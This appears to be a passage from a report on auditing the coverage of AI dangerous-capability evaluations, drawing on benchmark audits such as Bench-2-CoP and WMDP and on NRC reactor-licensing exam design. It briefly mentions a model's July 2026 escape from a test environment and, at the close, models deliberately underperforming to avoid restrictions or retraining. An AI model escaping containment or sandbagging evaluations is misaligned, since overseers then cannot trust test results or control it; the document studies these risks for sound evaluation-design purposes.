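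The rule for inclusion can be quite strict. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audits public incidents and evaluations dated between 1 January 2025 and 26 September 2026. It includes an incident only if there is a primary source, such as the developer's own report, and excludes tests of a single exchange with a model. A fixed rule then turns the evidence into verdicts, so nobody can adjust a result by hand.

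Next, at least two people, preferably not the item writers, should separately label every item with its cell. They need a label for items outside the outline, such as the maze challenge in the hacking competition. They should also record each item's format, because a cell with plenty of items may contain only multiple-choice questions. If an item fits several cells, they choose one main cell so that the counts add up to the number of items.

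The auditors then check how well the labellers agree. Raw agreement is misleading for small cells. Suppose two labellers decide which of 100 items test a model's ability to avoid detection. Each picks ten, but they have only four in common. They agree on those four and on the 84 that neither picked, so their agreement is 88%. But two people who each picked ten items at random would agree on about 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

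κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. A value this low usually means the definition of the cell is vague. The auditors should rewrite the definition and have the items labelled again, rather than let a third person settle the disagreements, because that would leave the definition vague.

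### Counting items and merging near-duplicates

Suppose an audit of 300 cyber items, aimed at the outside criminal group from the earlier outline, gives these invented results:

| Cell | Planned share | Items | Actual share | Distinct tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | 15% | 12 | 4% | 10 |
| Getting into the network | 30% | 168 | 56% | 42 |
| Moving between systems | 20% | 60 | 20% | 48 |
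| Avoiding detection | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Causing damage | 15% | 30 | 10% | 28 |
| Outside the outline | 0% | 30 | 10% | 22 |
| All | 100% | 300 | 100% | 150 |

"Getting into the network" exceeds its planned share by 26 percentage points, and items outside the outline make up another 10% of the set. The designer would therefore have to replace 108 of the 300 items (36%) to match the plan. If evaluators report the unweighted percentage of items passed, a model that is good only at getting into networks could score 56%. Weighting the cells would prevent that, but the empty cell would still have no items.

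The number of items is more useful than the share for finding gaps. Researching the target has only 12 items, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of ±28 points. This cell is therefore close to being a gap even though it isn't empty.

The last column of the table shows how many tasks remain after the auditors merge *near-duplicates*, items so similar that a model able to do one can almost certainly do the other. Reading every pair to find them is impractical, since 300 items make 44,850 pairs. Software can flag pairs whose wording matches once it strips out names and numbers. It can also flag pairs where each model either passes both items or fails both, although two unrelated easy items will show that pattern too. A person then reads the flagged pairs and decides which to merge.

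In the example, merging changes the diagnosis. "Getting into the network" has 56% of the items but only 28% of the distinct tasks, slightly below its planned share. The designer can keep all 42 tasks in this area but use only one or two versions of each, hold the rest back to replace any that leak, and use the time saved to write items on avoiding detection.

Auditors should then check every empty or nearly empty cell against the outline. If the designer recorded why the cell has few or no items, the auditors judge that reason. Otherwise, they report a gap. This check can't find cells missing from the outline, because they have no row in the table. To look for missing cells, auditors can try to place each step of recent real incidents in the outline. A step that fits nowhere shows that the outline is incomplete.

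### An audit of 194,955 questions

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) carried out much of this procedure on a large scale in *Bench-2-CoP*. Their outline was the EU Code of Practice's list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities that bear on systemic risk. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label each question with every category it tested.

To check the model's labels, experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, including at least 30 from each benchmark. Gemini's kappa against the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the experts slightly less.

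The table shows the largest categories and those closest to severe harm. The third column gives each category's share of all the questions pooled together, and the last gives the average of its shares in the six benchmarks.

| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 54% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 29% | 17.2% |
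| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 19% | 31.2% |
| Processing images, audio or other media | 9,502 | 5% | 7.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The 61.6% for hallucination and 31.2% for reliability don't add up to 93% of the questions, because one question can have both labels. The paper's abstract calls them shares of the questions relevant to regulation, but they match the counts only as shares of all questions. Bias is second in one column and third in the other because nearly all the bias questions come from a single benchmark, BBQ.

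Some categories have less coverage than their large question counts suggest. MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects, supplies over 80% of the hallucination questions. Most are ordinary factual questions, labeled this way because a wrong answer could be a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues point out that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. They also explain that most questions about other media only describe a picture in words.

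Auditors should read a sample of items whenever different categories have nearly identical counts, because the labels may be wrong. In Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert-written questions, Gemini labelled 1,852 questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, 1,852 as testing hallucination and 1,855 as testing reliability. The paper concludes that this benchmark treats harmful use as a high priority, but Gemini more likely attached the same three labels to the same questions.

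Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four systemic risks. Coverage was 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is so high because they counted hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern persuading or deceiving people. The CBRN figure is also inflated, because only 17 of the 3,396 labels behind that figure are for CBRN capabilities, and most of the others concern harmful or unlawful behaviour in general.

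### How far the zeros can be trusted

The three zeros are the study's most alarming result. Prandi and colleagues argue that they would hold despite a fair amount of labelling error. This is probably true, because nobody designed these six benchmarks to test whether a model can copy itself or escape oversight. But the kappas provide almost no support for the claim. If Gemini's count of 17 CBRN questions is right, a sample like the 597 hand-labelled questions would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them. The hand-labelled check therefore couldn't show whether Gemini recognises such questions, and the same problem affects every very rare category.

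Auditors could easily test whether a count of zero reflects a real gap by mixing in 50 items from a specialist set, such as tasks on evading monitoring, and seeing how many the labelling model finds. If it finds 48, a zero for that category among the original items is convincing evidence of a gap. If it finds ten, the zero may only mean that the model fails to recognise items in that category.

The total of 194,955 also appears to include a lot of training data. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, but the study counts 115,700, which is exactly the test set plus the 99,842 auxiliary training questions, 1,531 validation questions and 285 prompt examples in MMLU's public release. Developers report scores on the test questions, so about half of the audited corpus doesn't directly contribute to any published score.

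Leaving out the extra questions would reduce the corpus to 93,297. Bias would then make up at least 58% of it and hallucination at most 34%, even if every MMLU test question counted towards hallucination. The averages over benchmarks are much less sensitive because MMLU is only one of six. Hallucination's average would be between 49% and 66%, and the zeros would not change.

The choice of benchmarks limits the result more than any of this. The team looked for benchmarks that five large developers commonly report, then selected those that seemed most relevant to the Code, which left mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The commonly reported benchmarks included SecureBio's biological tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use, but these aren't among the six selected. The team also left out coding tests, although programming is a large part of automated AI research, one of the categories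 with no questions.

So the study supports its more careful conclusion, that these public benchmarks can't demonstrate compliance with the Code on their own. It doesn't show that nobody tests for dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but they object that those tests aren't part of any standard public record.

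Adding one specialist set, the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP, would raise the CBRN count from 17 to 1,698 and the cyber count from 31 to 2,018. Each area would still make up only about 1% of the corpus, but that can be enough for a precise estimate, since 1,698 independent items would give a margin of error of about ±2 points.

### What WMDP contains

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 3,668 questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop, or about $55 each. The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of the best models, but many later evaluations have reused it. Its composition is as follows:

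| Area | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% |
| Biosecurity | 1,273 | 35% |
| Chemical security | 408 | 11% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0 | 0% |

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) paper opens with a US executive order that named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, as well as cyber threats. A developer that used WMDP as its whole CBRN section would have no radiological or nuclear items. A low score would be mildly reassuring about biology and chemistry but would provide no evidence about nuclear weapons.

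The distribution within areas is uneven too. In the cyber area, the counts by stage of attack are:

| Stage | Questions | Share of cyber questions |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 271 | 14% |
| Reconnaissance | 20 | 1% |
| Weaponization and vulnerability discovery | 1,242 | 63% |
| Exploitation | 272 | 14% |
| Post-exploitation | 182 | 9% |

Li and colleagues emphasize weaponization because it is often the hardest stage, language models seem well suited to it, and much less skilled people can use an attack once someone has packaged it. This is a good reason to give the stage most of the questions, but it doesn't explain why reconnaissance has only 20 while background knowledge has 271. In Google DeepMind's later survey of attack costs, reconnaissance accounted for 19% of the average cost. A team reusing WMDP for a threat model in which reconnaissance matters would have to write more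 questions about it.

In WMDP's chemistry set, the largest category is general knowledge, with 127 of the 408 questions, and the smallest is bypassing detection, with 15. A score near 50% on 15 questions could reflect a true pass rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%, so a designer couldn't get a precise separate result for bypassing detection from WMDP.

### Evaluations that developers report

Outsiders can rarely audit a developer's own item sets because they see only the system card, the report the developer publishes with a model. They can, however, count the evaluations it names. In June 2025, Epoch AI found ten biological evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. About 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations and 50% of OpenAI's were question-and-answer benchmarks, compared with 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch found no published information on whether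 xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had run any biological evaluations.

These models are old, and the counts cover only one threat area, so they can't show how a developer divides its effort between biology and cyber. Counting named evaluations is also crude. One may be a set of 1,273 questions and another a single trial with human participants, and a developer could raise its count by reporting two halves of a test separately.

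Some developers report testing effort instead of item counts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developer Reflection commissioned 1,500 hours of outside red teaming on harms that included biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, privacy violations and self-harm. This list includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which WMDP omits, but the single total doesn't show how many hours went to each area.

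A useful count would give the number of items, distinct tasks and hours of expert work for each threat area. A developer could publish all three numbers without describing any item.

### How item sets become lopsided

The easiest capabilities to score tend to get the most items. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can design hazardous mutations. Its risk categories come from international guidelines, but the researchers kept a scenario only if public databases already contained good measurements of the relevant mutations. This let them score the designs without producing anything dangerous or relying on another AI model's judgement.

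The filter also let the available data influence the balance of the benchmark. Of the 30 scenarios, immune evasion and drug resistance have six each, while agricultural and ecological risks have one. The overall score weights every scenario equally, so the first two categories each make up 20% of it and agriculture makes up 3%. If the eight categories counted equally, agriculture would make up 12.5%. Past research on proteins can't establish whether agriculture is a minor enough concern to justify the lower weight. An auditor could measure how much the filter distorted the balance by comparing the number of candidate scenarios in each category before and after filtering.

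Ease of scoring affects the format of items as well. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on single-turn interactions, in which the model gives one answer and the test ends. Some 89% use a fixed set of data and 79% reduce safety to pass or fail. A collection of such benchmarks could have items in every cell of an outline and still not test whether a model can carry out a long attack. Yu and colleagues also classified 81% of the benchmarks as testing only known risks, specified in advance. (They coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. The sample also covers topics such as bias and toxicity, so the percentages may be different for tests of dangerous capabilities.)

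The experts available to write items have a similar effect, as they did in the bacterial threat outline. Academics and consultants in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote WMDP's questions, so it isn't surprising that none concern nuclear weapons. A team can hire specialists for a neglected cell once it notices that the cell is empty.

Keeping sensitive questions out of a public dataset removes items from the cells where they matter most. Li and colleagues excluded every question from WMDP that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, where two more experts checked each question. They also deliberately added little about the release of pandemic agents. These decisions were responsible for a public dataset, but they left WMDP with relatively more cyber questions and fewer of the most dangerous biological ones. A developer can fill the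 missing cells with private items if it remembers that the questions were left out because they were sensitive.

Secrecy also makes gaps harder to find. Epoch AI found that developers described most of their private evaluations too briefly for anyone to tell what they measured. In one trial, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement on a 25% baseline as a sign of significant additional risk. This would require a score of 125%, but Anthropic didn't specify in its published description whether the scale went that high. Disclosing the scale's range seems unlikely to help an attacker, so at least some of the missing detail was probably left out for reasons other than safety.

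Evaluators often reuse existing item sets because they are cheap and allow comparisons with earlier models. The public biological benchmarks that Epoch AI encountered most often were the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of WMDP, and parts of LAB-Bench. Only the first targets practical knowledge relevant to creating animal viruses. WMDP's creators built it partly for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench measures how useful a model is as a research assistant. A team that adopts all three also adopts their priorities, and may have no items on steps that none of them was designed to cover.

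According to Epoch AI, the developers' tests hardly covered hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, two of the main reasons to doubt that a chatbot could help an amateur build a weapon. Tests of physical work are expensive, and Epoch suggested running them perhaps every six months. It also thought Anthropic was right to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 despite these gaps, because the evidence couldn't rule out the danger.

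Finally, some cells are empty because a developer has excluded the whole threat area. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve developers' published policies and found that nine monitored two to four risk areas, mostly without explaining their choice. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they had left out. No developer published estimates of probability or severity that would let outsiders compare the areas. The assessment covers only what is in the policies, so a developer may have better reasons internally. It also predates Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026.

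Cohere explained that it left out radiological and nuclear risks, autonomy and self-replication because it considered studies of these risks "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Explaining an exclusion is more helpful than not explaining it, and a company with few evaluators may sensibly avoid tests that nobody knows how to interpret. But the quality of the research doesn't show how large the risk is. If every developer did the same, areas with poor tests would get no items, and nobody would have much reason to develop better ones.

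### When uneven counts are justified

An item set can be uneven for good reasons. A cell may have many items because the threat is severe or the model is close to the threshold. It may have few because attackers need no help with that step, or because another organisation, such as a government institute in the case of nuclear weapons, is better placed to test it.

Individual benchmarks may not need to be balanced, but the whole collection of evaluations behind a decision should cover the outline. BBQ devotes 93% of its questions to bias because that is its purpose, so it shouldn't be criticised for omitting cyberattacks. Prandi and colleagues accept this, and suggest either one balanced benchmark for the Code or a portfolio of specialised ones aimed at the worst gaps. The portfolio seems more practical, since a virology question and a simulated computer network have little in common, but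 someone must then be responsible for auditing the whole portfolio.

The difficulty is that almost any distribution looks justified if its designer can choose the reason afterwards. A team that happened to know many virologists can always say that viruses are the greatest danger. To make the defence checkable, developers should publish a table with a row for each cell, or for broader groups of cells where the details would be hazardous, giving:

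- the planned share, the reason for it, and the date on which the team set it
- the number of items and of distinct tasks
- the formats, such as short questions or scenarios
- the number of items difficult enough to bear on the threshold
- for a thin or empty cell, the reason and the name of anyone else who tests it

The date shows whether the team set a share before seeing any results, in which case it can't have chosen the share to excuse them. Naming the organisation responsible for a cell helps because two organisations can each assume that the other is covering it. If a developer leaves nuclear weapons testing to a government institute, readers should be able to find out whether the institute tested this model.

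A stated reason for an allocation also has to match the item counts. If a team says it allocated items by severity, the cells with the highest estimated harm should have the most items, after allowing for any minimum per cell. If it says it allocated them by what novices need, the steps novices find hardest should have more items than the steps they can already manage. A reason that explains only the largest cell, like WMDP's reason for emphasising weaponization, justifies only that cell's share of the items.

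Yu and colleagues similarly recommend that every safety benchmark specify the risks it covers, those it leaves out, and its assumptions about how people will use the model. By their count, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) did something like this, although the paper is unclear about exactly what they counted. Few benchmarks could have justified allocating items by severity, because only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for those levels.

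## What licensing and certification tests do, and what carries over to AI

Even when a team fixes each cell's share of the items in advance, its item writers can still choose the topics they find easiest to write about. The examiners who license nuclear reactor operators in the United States prevent this by drawing topics at random within fixed quotas and recording every topic they reject. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences, sets out the rules in *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021, Revision 12, September 2021).

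Reactor operators work the controls, and senior reactor operators direct them. Applicants for either job take a written exam, a walkthrough of up to 15 individual tasks, and a simulator test. On the written exam, reactor operator applicants answer 75 multiple-choice questions. Senior applicants normally answer those plus another 25 about the senior job.

### From a catalogue to quotas

The written exam starts from a catalogue of statements about what an operator has to know or be able to do. Each statement has a separate importance rating for each of the two jobs, on a five-point scale. Examiners normally use only statements rated 2.5 or higher, and need a plant-specific reason to use one rated lower.

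After that, fixed quotas determine the number of questions, so a statement rated 4.6 gets no more questions than one rated 3.0. This is a much cruder use of expert judgement than the risk weights calculated earlier, but it is less fragile, because an error in a rating matters only if it moves the statement across the cut-off.

The NRC divides the exam into four tiers, and splits two of them into a more and a less important group. For the most common type of boiling-water reactor, the reactor operator's exam looks like this:

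| Tier | Group | Topics on the form | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and abnormal events | 1 | 21 | 20 |
| Emergencies and abnormal events | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Plant systems | 1 | 24 | 26 |
| Plant systems | 2 | 34 | 11 |
| Generic knowledge, such as radiation control | none | 4 categories | 6 |
| Theory | none | 2 categories | 6 |

A few topics don't apply to every plant. Nearly every topic in Group 1 therefore gets a question on each exam, while a topic in Group 2 has roughly a one in three chance of getting one. Applicants can't safely ignore the minor topics, even though examiners don't have to test all of them. Pressurised-water reactors have slightly different group quotas but the same totals for each tier.

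### Drawing the topics

The NRC's regional office draws the topics, and the company that runs the plant often writes the questions. The company can object to a topic but can't pick a more convenient one.

The examiner draws in three stages, first the event or system, then a category of knowledge or ability (six for emergencies, eleven for systems), then a single statement within that category. The method can be as simple as drawing numbered tokens from a container. If a group has 23 systems and a quota of 26 questions, each system gets one question and the examiner draws three tokens to choose which systems get a second. If a group has more topics than questions, the examiner draws tokens to choose which topics appear. Other methods are acceptable if they are reproducible, easy to understand and free of bias. The NRC also has an online tool, the *Operator License Exam Outline Generator*,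 but its users remain responsible for checking that the result follows the rules.

Chance could still produce a lopsided exam, so examiners use every topic in a group once before using any twice, and avoid taking more than two questions from one system. They also need at least two questions from each applicable category, so that the exam still covers the category if one question is faulty.

### Recording what the examiners reject

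If nobody can write a good question on the topic drawn, the writer has to get the chief examiner's agreement to drop it, and the chief examiner then draws a replacement at random. A form records the topic's place in the outline, the rejected statement and the reason for rejecting it.

The common reasons the NRC lists for rejecting a topic are that it isn't relevant at that plant, that a sound question would take an unreasonable amount of work to write, or that the simulator is a better place to test it. However, writers can't reject a topic just because the company left it out of its training. Without this rule, a gap in the training could produce the same gap in the exam, and nobody would notice either gap.

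An AI developer's test can have the same problem. If the biology team has no expert on a topic, the team may not have studied the risk or written items about it. The record should list such a topic as a gap.

### A small outline built by these rules

Suppose a designer wants eight cyber items about an outside criminal group. (The ratings and draws are invented.) A panel lists eleven topics and rates laundering the proceeds at 2.1, below the cut-off, so that topic drops out. The designer puts four of the remaining ten topics in Group 1, with a quota of six items, and the other six in Group 2, with a quota of two.

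Each Group 1 topic gets one item, and the two extra items go by random draw to getting into the network and avoiding detection. The topics drawn from Group 2 are keeping access and hiding the attack's origin. Each item is then randomly assigned to be a knowledge question, an analysis or a hands-on task, and each type must appear at least twice.

The writer then reports that a hands-on task about hiding the attack's origin would be meaningless in a closed test network, where there is no outside world to hide in. The person who runs the draw accepts this, records the reason and draws a replacement, recovering from a failed step. The final outline is:

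| Topic | Rating | Group | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 4.6 | 1 | 1 knowledge, 1 hands-on |
| Causing damage | 4.5 | 1 | 1 knowledge |
| Avoiding detection | 4.4 | 1 | 1 analysis, 1 hands-on |
| Moving between systems | 4.2 | 1 | 1 analysis |
| Keeping access | 3.6 | 2 | 1 hands-on |
| Recovering from a failed step | 3.5 | 2 | 1 analysis |
| Stealing data | 3.4 | 2 | none (not drawn) |
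| Controlling infected machines | 3.2 | 2 | none (not drawn) |
| Researching the target | 3.1 | 2 | none (not drawn) |
| Hiding the attack's origin | 2.9 | 2 | none (drawn, then rejected) |

An auditor can see why each of the four empty rows is empty. Eight items are far too few for a real test, but the procedure would be the same with 80 or 800.

### Difficulty and the pass mark

Reactor operator applicants must answer at least 60 of the 75 questions correctly (80%) to pass. Senior applicants who take the whole exam need at least 80% overall and at least 70% on the 25 questions written for senior applicants.

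The NRC wants questions that about 70–90% of applicants should answer correctly, so that their difficulty is close to the pass mark. It warns against reaching the right average by mixing very easy and very hard questions. If everyone can answer half the questions and only 60% of applicants can answer the other half, the expected average is 80%, but the easy half doesn't help distinguish between applicants. The NRC also requires 50–60% of the reactor operator's questions to test comprehension or analysis rather than memory.

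AI evaluators don't have to choose items that a test-taker at the threshold has an 80% chance of passing. Such an item gives only about two thirds as much information as an equally discriminating item that they have a 50% chance of passing.

A more serious limitation of the written exam as a model for AI tests is that its single total can hide a complete failure in one subject. An applicant who misses all 12 questions on generic knowledge and theory, but answers the rest correctly, scores 84% and passes. An applicant can also pass by luck. Someone who could answer 75% of all the questions that the examiners might have asked has about a one in five chance of getting at least 60 of 75 right. These weaknesses matter less in licensing because applicants also have to pass the walkthrough and the simulator test.

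The quotas still matter after the exam. If examiners delete seven or more faulty questions from the reactor operator exam, they must check that the remaining questions still follow the outline. If the gaps in coverage are serious enough, the NRC can void the exam. AI evaluators who remove broken items could easily adopt the same check.

### What every simulator scenario has to contain

In the simulator test, a crew deals with a series of problems in a replica of the control room, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. The NRC sets targets for what the scenarios contain:

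| Feature | Target per scenario |
|---|---|
| Abnormal events | 2–4 |
| Major transients, such as a loss of outside power that triggers the automatic safety systems | 1–2 |
| Further failures after the crew starts using emergency procedures | 1–2 |
| Emergency procedures that require substantial action | 1–2 |
| Contingency procedures for severely degraded conditions | 1 in the whole set of scenarios |
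| Critical tasks identified in advance | 2 or more |

The NRC's older checklists set a target of five to eight malfunctions per scenario. In Revision 12, the NRC merged the scenario checklist into a broader one, and the current table of targets for initial licensing has no figure for total malfunctions. The chief examiner can approve a scenario outside the table's ranges by documenting why it is still suitable, but every scenario must have at least two critical tasks.

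Minimums also apply to each applicant over the whole test. A reactor operator has to deal with at least four instrument or component failures and two major transients, among other events. Most events count only if the applicant takes a visible action that gives evidence of competence. Asking a colleague by phone to close a valve doesn't show that the applicant can operate the controls.

Failures that occur after the crew has started its emergency procedures are especially useful because they can force the operators to abandon a plan that was working, which tests whether they can recover. The NRC also warns that counting a scenario's features doesn't measure its difficulty. A scenario with several unrelated failures may be easier than one with a single failure that takes careful diagnosis.

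### What happens when an applicant misses a critical task

A critical task is an action that the safety of the plant or the public depends on. It needs a cue for the crew to act, feedback on whether the action worked, a realistic way to succeed, and a measurable limit. "Start the pump if pressure falls below 1,400 psi" lacks such a limit, because an operator who waits until the pressure reaches zero has still complied.

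Examiners grade several competencies, each made up of rating factors scored from 0 to 3. An applicant loses one point for an ordinary mistake, two for a significant one, and three for missing a critical task, though the rules for communication are more lenient. The applicant generally needs a weighted average above 1.8 in every competency.

For example, a senior operator's use of procedures has three rating factors, weighted 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34. If a missed critical task reduces the first factor to zero and the others are perfect, the grade is (0 × 0.33) + (3 × 0.33) + (3 × 0.34) = 2.01, which still passes. One ordinary mistake on the second factor reduces the grade to 1.68, which fails. An applicant who misses two critical tasks fails the simulator test whatever the averages are.

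Examiners can also add critical tasks afterwards. If an applicant creates a serious danger that nobody planned, preventing it becomes a critical task that the applicant has failed. Applicants remain responsible even if a colleague corrects the mistake in time. An equivalent rule for AI would have covered the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment. Evaluators would have recorded the break-in as a critical result even though no item tested for it.

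### How regulators choose driving scenarios

UN Regulation 157 covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and brake a car on motorways and similar roads. The version adopted in 2020 limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The regulation specifies types of situation rather than a complete set of fixed tests. The system has to stay in its lane, follow another car, and avoid an obstacle or person in its way. It also has to cope when a car cuts in from the next lane, or when the car ahead moves aside and reveals something stationary. The technical service, the body that conducts or witnesses the tests, chooses details such as speeds and distances and records them so that others can repeat the test. These situations are a minimum, and testers can try other conditions the system is supposed to handle.

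AI evaluators could likewise publish the kinds of obstacles in a cyber scenario but keep the network layout and the order of events secret. A developer would know what the test covers but couldn't tune a model to the specific network in the test.

The regulation's guidance on critical traffic situations also uses a simple model of a competent and careful human driver, with a set reaction time and braking force. The model is a reference for separating collisions that such a driver could avoid from those nobody could reasonably prevent. For AI, the comparable reference would be how a novice or an expert performs on the same scenario. The comparison is harder for biological attacks, which are far rarer than driving.

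### How TIBER-EU turns intelligence into attacks

TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank first published in 2018, is a framework for testing the defences of banks and other financial institutions. Testers attack the institution's live systems while most of its staff don't know about the test.

A small control team inside the institution first identifies its critical functions, such as making payments, and the systems that support them. A threat intelligence provider then studies who might attack this institution, what they would want and how they usually work, and uses this to develop scenarios. A separate team of testers turns the scenarios into a detailed attack plan. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, so that they can still test the later stages. The test produces a list of weaknesses and a plan for fixing them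 rather than a pass or fail.

The most useful lesson for AI is that each scenario can be traced to a particular attacker, a target and evidence about both. Government institutes could supply some of that evidence. A leg-up, meaning help that gets testers past a step, is also a practical way to start a model in the middle of a scenario.

However, a bank only has to consider attacks on itself. People could use an AI model against thousands of organisations, so evaluators have to choose a few targets to represent the rest. Threat intelligence also describes existing attackers better than it describes people who will become capable only with the model's help. The framework allows forward-looking scenarios, and AI tests probably need a larger share of them.

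### Which practices carry over

Quotas, draws, rejection records and required features are ways of choosing what to test, so they need relatively little adaptation for AI. The rules for reusing questions and judging scores depend much more on the test-taker being a person who wants a licence.

| Practice | What AI evaluators can adopt | What they need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | Shares set before anyone writes an item | Enough items for a separate verdict wherever there is a separate threshold |
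| Importance cut-off | Ratings that decide only which topics are eligible | A few items on low-rated topics, in case the raters are wrong |
| Random draw | A draw by someone other than the item writers | No draw for topics that could be decisive on their own, since these always need items |
| Rejection record | A log of rejected topics, reasons and replacements | A restricted version if the topic itself is hazardous |
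| Required scenario features | Minimum numbers of failures and critical tasks | Features based on the threat model |
| Question bank | Modified versions of old items | Much less reuse of unchanged items |
| Pass mark | Very little | A threshold based on harm |

For example, a rule for cyber scenarios could require one active defender, one tool that fails halfway through, and two critical tasks. The grading would reverse the NRC's, because success on the critical tasks would be the worrying result. Whether one success is enough to cause concern depends, as with separate verdicts, on whether an attacker would need help with both tasks.

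The rules would also address a conflict of interest. A power company wants its applicants to pass, and an AI developer usually wants its model to look safe. Separating the drawing of test items from the writing of them makes it harder for either to steer the test towards convenient topics.

### Showing ability and showing its absence

A licence requires evidence of competence, so an applicant who underperforms on the test is usually just delayed, which is inconvenient but safe. In a dangerous-capability test, underperformance can lead to the model's release. If evaluators write a poor prompt or forget to provide a necessary tool, the model might get a low score that looks reassuring.

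Random sampling makes this worse if evaluators rely on it alone. With 11 questions for 34 minor systems, each exam has about a 68% chance of omitting any particular system. An operator may be fit for the job without understanding one minor system, but a model that can do only one thing in the catalogue may still be dangerous if an attacker lacks that capability.

This objection is strong against treating a low score as a certificate of safety, but weaker against using the methods at all. Evaluators often want to show that a model has crossed a threshold, just as licensing exams are used to show that a candidate has. To support the claim that a model has not crossed it, they should test every topic that could be decisive and choose the items within each topic at random. Operators train extensively before the exam, so a fair comparison would give the model comparable preparation.

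### Threats without a profession

The NRC's catalogue describes a job that people do every day, with written procedures for much of it. Examiners can judge a question's difficulty by asking whether at least 80% of working operators would know the answer. Evaluators can't judge questions about bioterrorism this way, because they can't consult the people who practice it.

A practice analysis is easier in some threat areas than in others. It would be quite feasible for automated AI research, because AI research is an existing profession and many AI researchers work for the companies running the tests. For cyberattacks, penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems, do much of what an attacker does. Biological attacks are harder to analyse this way because virologists know the science but have no experience of the rest of the attack.

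Quotas and rejection records expose a catalogue's weaknesses, but drawing items from it at random can't fix them. If two panels produce different catalogues, evaluators can draw some items from each and see whether the conclusion changes. This would make better use of the experts' disagreement than forcing them to agree on one catalogue.

### Uneven abilities

If evaluators draw items at random from a catalogue, the average score is an unbiased estimate of performance on the whole catalogue, whether a person or a model takes the test. Some people object that human exams rely on correlated abilities, while a model may do very well at one task and fail a similar one. The psychometric reply is that the basic sampling argument doesn't require abilities to be correlated.

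Unevenness affects the precision of the estimate, but the NRC's habit of spreading questions over many topics deals with much of this. Suppose a person passes half the items in every topic, while a model passes every item in half the topics and none in the others. Both have a true average of 50%. With 60 items drawn from a large catalogue, the 95% margins are:

| Design | Person with even abilities | Model with uneven abilities |
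|---|---|---|
| 10 topics with 6 items each | ±13 points | ±31 points |
| 60 topics with 1 item each | ±13 points | ±13 points |

With one item per topic, the unevenness no longer makes the average less precise, so the second design is better for uneven models and no worse for people.

The average score on a broad sample doesn't show which topics the model has mastered, because one item per topic is too little evidence. An evaluator could use the broad sample to estimate the model's overall ability, then write more items for topics near the ones the model passed. These extra items must stay out of the original average, since they would bias it towards the model's strengths.

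### Memorised items

The NRC allows up to 56 of the 75 questions on the reactor operator exam to be taken unchanged from banks of old questions. This may be acceptable for people, because learning a whole bank takes a lot of work and probably teaches them something about reactors, but a model could memorise the bank during training.

Suppose a test-taker has memorized the answers to all 56 reused questions and guesses on the other 19, each with four options. They would get about five of those right, for a total of 61 and a pass. They need only four correct guesses to pass, and the chance of getting at least four is about 74%. AI evaluations used to support decisions should therefore set the quota for unchanged public items close to zero.

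The NRC's rules for modifying old questions are more useful. A writer can change a condition so that one of the old wrong answers becomes correct. Changing a pump's number doesn't count if the number makes no difference. AI evaluators can give a model both versions and check whether it repeats the old answer. Such a pair provides better evidence of memorisation than two unrelated questions of similar difficulty.

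The simulator rules address the same problem. Each scenario must include at least two events that either didn't appear in the plant's previous two licensing exams or now require different actions. Examiners also vary the warning signs, so that a small leak doesn't always lead to the same large one.

### Test-takers that want to fail

Licensing exams guard well against cheating but barely at all against deliberate failure, because applicants have no reason to fail. An AI model might underperform to avoid restrictions or retraining, or because its developer trained it to avoid certain subjects.

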